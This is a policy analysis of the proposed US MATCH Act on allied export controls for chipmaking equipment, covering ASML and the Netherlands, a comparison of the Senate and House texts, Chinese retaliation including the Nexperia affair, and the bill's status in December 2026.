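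Secrecy let Tokyo and The Hague present their rules as national decisions aimed at no particular country, which gave Beijing less reason to single them out. But it also meant that companies and parliaments couldn't check whether the other governments were keeping to the agreement. In his work on sanctions, Drezner argues that international organisations help coalitions last by reassuring members that the others are complying.

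The bargaining continued after the rules took effect. ASML had licences to ship some of its best immersion machines until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024, it announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two models, the 2050i and the 2100i. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for some of the last shipments to stop. An informal arrangement let Washington raise concerns about individual deliveries, but left ASML unsure whether a licence would stay valid until the machine shipped.

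Washington applied more direct pressure over the 1970i and 1980i. Under an American rule that took effect in November 2023, some sales of these models needed a US licence unless the Netherlands controlled the machines itself. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials had warned allies they might extend the foreign direct product rule to companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. The Dutch controls followed 295 days after the American rule took effect.

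The Dutch case is the closest precedent for the MATCH Act, because Washington claimed jurisdiction first and gave it up once the Netherlands acted. The order of events suggests that the pressure worked, though the Dutch government gave security reasons and may have wanted the controls anyway. The Dutch controls mainly returned the decision to The Hague, so the case is better evidence that pressure can change an ally's rules than that it can reduce sales.

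### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. Japan and South Korea signed at the launch. The Netherlands attended but did not sign until June 2026.

The signatories promise to cooperate on investment and supply risks and to protect sensitive technology. The declaration is political and doesn't oblige a government to control a particular machine, refuse a licence or stop its engineers from servicing a Chinese factory. It sets no penalty for a government that does none of these things.

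The Dutch government could therefore sign Pax Silica and still oppose American curbs on equipment. In the same month, Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Regular meetings under Pax Silica may make later agreements easier, but the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many countries have matching export controls.

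### How the MATCH Act would work

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. Two early versions differ in ways that matter to allies. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is the bill as introduced on 13 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is a replacement text for the House bill, dated 20 April. Negotiators may have changed the terms since.

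| | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the equipment and factories | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Officials tell Congress how the talks are going | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Deadline for allies to align | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Last possible deadline | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| Licences for servicing | Required, with a policy of denial | Required, with no explicit policy of denial |
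| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the President signed the House substitute on 20 December 2026, for example, allies would have until 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the extension. Under the Senate bill, the deadline would be 19 May, or 17 August with the extension.

**Listing the equipment.** BIS and the State Department would identify "chokepoint" machines and components that China and other countries of concern can't make for themselves. Under the Senate bill, a machine stays on the list unless those countries can meet at least 75% of their own current demand and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use their version as the market leader's. If Chinese factories want 100 etching machines a year and Chinese toolmakers can supply only 60, the foreign machine stays on the list however good the Chinese one is.

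The Senate bill applies this test as of the day the law takes effect. Under the House substitute, the test is only whether a country of concern produces the machine in "high volume" and with comparable capabilities. The substitute sets no fixed date, so a machine could come off the list as Chinese toolmakers catch up.

The Senate list would automatically include machines such as every immersion DUV machine and all cryogenic etching equipment. The House substitute relies instead on entries in the American control list and on machines for which the United States or an ally already presumes that license applications will be denied. It also directs officials to consider components such as optics, lasers and DUV light sources, which allied controls have mostly left out.

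**Listing the factories.** Both versions cover Chinese toolmakers and Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Senate bill also names Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and covers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT by reference to an earlier law. It extends to their affiliates and to companies with which they have joint ventures or research agreements. This breadth would deal with the problem of unlisted affiliates, but it risks including many harmless firms.

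The House substitute no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. It covers SMIC, YMTC and CXMT only if American rules on users or uses already restricted them on 1 January 2026. A Huawei plant would still be on the list if it made advanced chips or chipmaking equipment.

Both versions exempt a company's existing factories in China from the countrywide controls if the company is from outside the countries of concern and keeps control of the factories. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore go on supplying their Chinese plants. A plant built after the law took effect would not get the same exemption.

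American diplomats would immediately begin asking each supplier country to impose countrywide controls on the listed equipment and adopt a policy of refusing almost all sales to the listed factories. An ally could use different legal means if they had "the same practical effect". The Netherlands could therefore keep its country-neutral law, as long as Dutch officials refused the licences.

The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, as the best and most sustainable route to alignment. But it only directs officials to assess possible incentives, and neither version provides money for them. Compensation for lost sales, which would in theory make an agreement easier to reach, would need another source of funding.

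The government could extend the deadline once if it certified that the delay served national security and that an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps. It would also have to report what it had done to prevent stockpiling. Neither version of the bill contains a similar duty for the original period, although Chinese factories could use those months to buy the machines the bill would control.

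**Extending American jurisdiction.** If an ally had not aligned its controls in time, Commerce would have to apply American controls to that ally's listed equipment. Those controls could reach foreign machines with any controlled American content, however little, and machines containing a chip presumably made with American technology. Commerce could assert jurisdiction over the machine itself, restrict the American components inside it, or remove the exemptions Japan and the Netherlands received in December 2024.

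ASML would find it hard to avoid the controls by redesigning its machines, because their light sources come from its American subsidiary, Cymer. Under the House substitute, BIS would write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties.

Both versions of the MATCH Act define servicing to include repairs, installation, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance. The sponsors' summary describes a ban on servicing, and the Senate text supports that description. The House substitute would make Commerce require a licence for servicing at the listed factories, but the clause does not say that Commerce must refuse the licence. A later clause calls for officials to certify that they review applications "under the same standard", which could mean the same standard for all countries or the presumption of denial that applies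 to sales.

**Releasing an ally.** Once an ally had adopted the controls, the United States could lift its own from that country's goods. Both texts use the word "may", so the ally would have no guarantee. If the ally were later found to have weakened its controls, the United States would have 60 days from the finding to restore its own. The House substitute counts lenient licensing as weakening, which is sensible because a control list has little effect if officials approve every application.

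The June amendment kept the 240-day deadline but made some concessions. Officials would consult allies when drawing up the lists and could give Congress their findings in confidence. Confidentiality would let an ally tighten its licensing quietly, as the Dutch and Japanese did in 2023, but would make it harder for outside researchers to tell whether the controls matched.

The deadlines look demanding compared with the earlier record. In 2023, the Netherlands took 217 days after reaching an understanding to put its rules into force. At that pace, it would have missed a 150-day deadline, and a 240-day deadline would have left it about three weeks to negotiate.

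### The case for the Act

*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act; Level the Global Playing Field* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) presents the sponsors' complaints that controls on named companies fail because Beijing "easily bypasses" them with front companies, and that American toolmakers lose sales to allied competitors who face weaker rules. Countrywide controls would address the first problem because a new company in China would also need a licence. Common rules for American and allied toolmakers would address the second.

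McGuire endorsed the bill in the same announcement, saying that China was exploiting the differences between American and allied controls. McGuire had already argued before Congress that Washington should use its leverage over foreign machines if allies wouldn't align voluntarily. Allies hold out mainly because their companies can keep selling, and a credible American claim of jurisdiction over those companies' machines would remove that incentive. It could also give allies such as Japan and the Netherlands less reason to fear losing orders to each other's companies, because American rules would cover whichever country didn't act.

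A statute may be more credible than a warning from officials because the administration couldn't quietly drop it in exchange for a trade concession. The House substitute also protects American firms from being restricted alone again by providing that nothing in the Act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allied controls don't match in practice. This is hard to reconcile with another clause, which directs Commerce to tighten the rules on American equipment by the same deadline whether or not allies have acted.

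The complaint about fairness is stronger for some products than for others. Different rules can shift orders from Applied Materials and Lam to Tokyo Electron, but a ban on ASML's immersion machines would win no orders for an American company, so the case for restricting ASML has to rest on security. Sales data give the sponsors some support on security, since Dutch and Japanese sales to restricted Chinese companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024.

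### The Dutch and European case against it

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Jetten also argued that Europe must be able to decide its own economic future, and other European governments backed him. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

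The argument about sovereignty is a serious one. The Dutch parliament can question a Dutch minister who refuses a licence, and ASML can take that minister to a Dutch court, but neither has similar power over an official in Washington. If the United States can decide for security reasons which Dutch machines go to China, it can also do so for commercial reasons, and a European government would struggle to tell which reason applied. The MATCH Act's sponsors emphasise levelling the field for American companies, which does little to ease the fear of commercial motives.

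They would reply that the Netherlands can avoid American jurisdiction by adopting the controls itself. The Dutch government would then still run the licensing, but it would have little choice about the policy. That is less sovereignty than the Dutch are defending, although it was enough to settle the dispute over the 1970i and 1980i.

Estimates of the commercial cost vary. Morningstar, an investment research firm cited by ABC News, estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales were at risk, equal to 15% to 21% of the company's 2025 revenue or 11% to 16% of the revenue it expects for 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion, or about €8.3 billion at the exchange rate ABC News uses.

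These are estimates of sales at risk, which may be much larger than the final loss. Morningstar thought ASML could redirect most of these sales to other customers because orders were so strong. This is plausible for new machines during the AI boom, but not for servicing, because a repair contract is tied to a machine already in China. The loss would also be larger if the boom ended while China still wanted foreign machines.

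ASML has warned for years that restrictions will encourage China to build its own equipment. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told Bloomberg that Chinese companies would eventually develop the machines themselves if they couldn't buy them. Nearly four years later, Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, saw no significant progress by Chinese lithography companies. That doesn't refute the warning, because Wennink expected the process to take time and Chinese factories could still buy many older Dutch machines. A complete ban would give those factories a stronger reason to accept inferior Chinese tools, but it would also deprive Chinese engineers of working machines to learn from.

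The claim that existing agreements make the Act unnecessary is the weakest part of the Dutch case. Those agreements leave simpler DUV machines and many named buyers outside Dutch controls, and 70% of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024. The Dutch government may consider such sales acceptable, but that is a policy disagreement that the current rules don't settle.

### China's position and its retaliation

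In July 2026, as US lawmakers moved to add three export control bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This argument is strongest for ordinary chips. Factories in China use immersion DUV machines to make AI processors, but also to make the chips in cars and appliances. If those factories lost foreign maintenance, customers in Europe and the United States could run short of chips too.

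Beijing is less convincing when it objects to other countries' long-arm rules, since it has given itself similar powers over goods made abroad with Chinese technology. It has also disrupted supply chains itself, often within days of a foreign restriction:

| Chinese measure | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2023: licences for exports of gallium and germanium to all countries | The Netherlands published its first DUV rule on 30 June |
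| 3 December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS extended its controls on equipment the day before |
| 4 October 2025: block on exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations | The Dutch government intervened in the company on 30 September |
| 9 October 2025: much wider controls on rare earths, including some foreign goods that contain them | BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September |

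Timing alone doesn't prove that each measure was retaliation, and Beijing was also fighting with Washington over tariffs. But Beijing has sometimes threatened allies more explicitly. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota reportedly feared losing access to minerals it needed to make cars.

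So far, China has not closed its market to ASML or Tokyo Electron, probably because its factories need their machines. The MATCH Act would weaken that reason for restraint. If the companies could no longer sell or repair their equipment in China, Beijing would have less to lose by punishing the Netherlands or Japan.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is based in the Netherlands, is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other goods. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Dutch court documents show that in June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption from the coming ownership rule.

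On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a law from 1952 to gain the power to block major decisions at Nexperia. The government said it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the chief executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers warned of shortages within weeks, and Honda had to cut production in North America.

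The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, negotiated with Beijing to restart chip shipments. China began to grant exemptions in November, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order.

The Nexperia affair is poor evidence about who would win a dispute over lithography machines, because Nexperia's factories depended on a plant in China, whereas China depends on ASML. It does show that Beijing can hurt a country's industry through an unrelated, ordinary product, and that the damage can spread to neighbouring countries before governments have agreed on a response.

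Dutch officials could also question American reliability. Washington had described the Affiliates Rule as a security measure but suspended it as part of a truce with Beijing, leaving the Netherlands to settle its dispute with China separately. A government that tightens its controls at American request has good reason to ask what will happen if Washington later wants a different deal.

### American chip sales and the request to allies

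American sales of AI chips raise the same doubt. BIS has loosened its controls on Nvidia's H20 and H200 since August 2025, and the US government has arranged to take a share of the revenue from such sales to China. Washington is now asking the Netherlands to give up billions in equipment sales, partly to keep China from making processors that an American company may be allowed to sell there.

A government could deny a country the machines and sell it some of the chips without contradicting itself, because a country that buys finished chips has to keep buying them, whereas one that buys the machines can become independent. Huang similarly argues that China should have access to older technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

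The American position can be consistent and still fail to persuade an ally. If the aim is to limit Chinese computing power now, H200 sales undermine it, and the Netherlands bears a cost while Nvidia earns money. If the aim is instead to keep China dependent, ASML can claim that selling older machines with Dutch maintenance contracts does that too. The American argument is strongest when it focuses on China's long-term ability to make chips, and weaker when officials speak of denying China AI altogether.

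Congress may narrow the gap. The defence bill includes Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act (WBIW, *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200.

The bill would still allow some American sales. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, quotes a clause that limits shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to users in the United States. If the clause compares sales of the same models, and American customers bought 400,000 of one model, Nvidia could sell up to 200,000 to China. The limit on that model would fall as American customers moved to newer chips. Even so, an ally whose equipment exports faced a presumption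 of denial would notice that an American company had a quota.

American voters seem to favour tighter limits. In a survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57% supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A law with public support and sponsors from both parties would give allies more assurance than an administration's policy, which the next trade negotiation could change.

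### Where the bill stood on 9 December 2026

The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on a common text. Reports about the MATCH Act conflicted in early December. On the morning of 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) described a possible delay. Later that day, House Republicans released the negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

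Techkoll, summarising the *South China Morning Post* and Bloomberg, lists the MATCH Act among the three chip bills in that text. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays the same news from Bloomberg, which expected Congress to pass the controls within days. The report of a delay was published before the text was released, so it was probably out of date by the evening.

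On 9 December the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. Neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text, but ABC News reported that a vote could come that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a contested measure to it is a good way to get that measure passed. However, Techkoll mentions fears that leaders might tie this one to a temporary budget, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the MATCH Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
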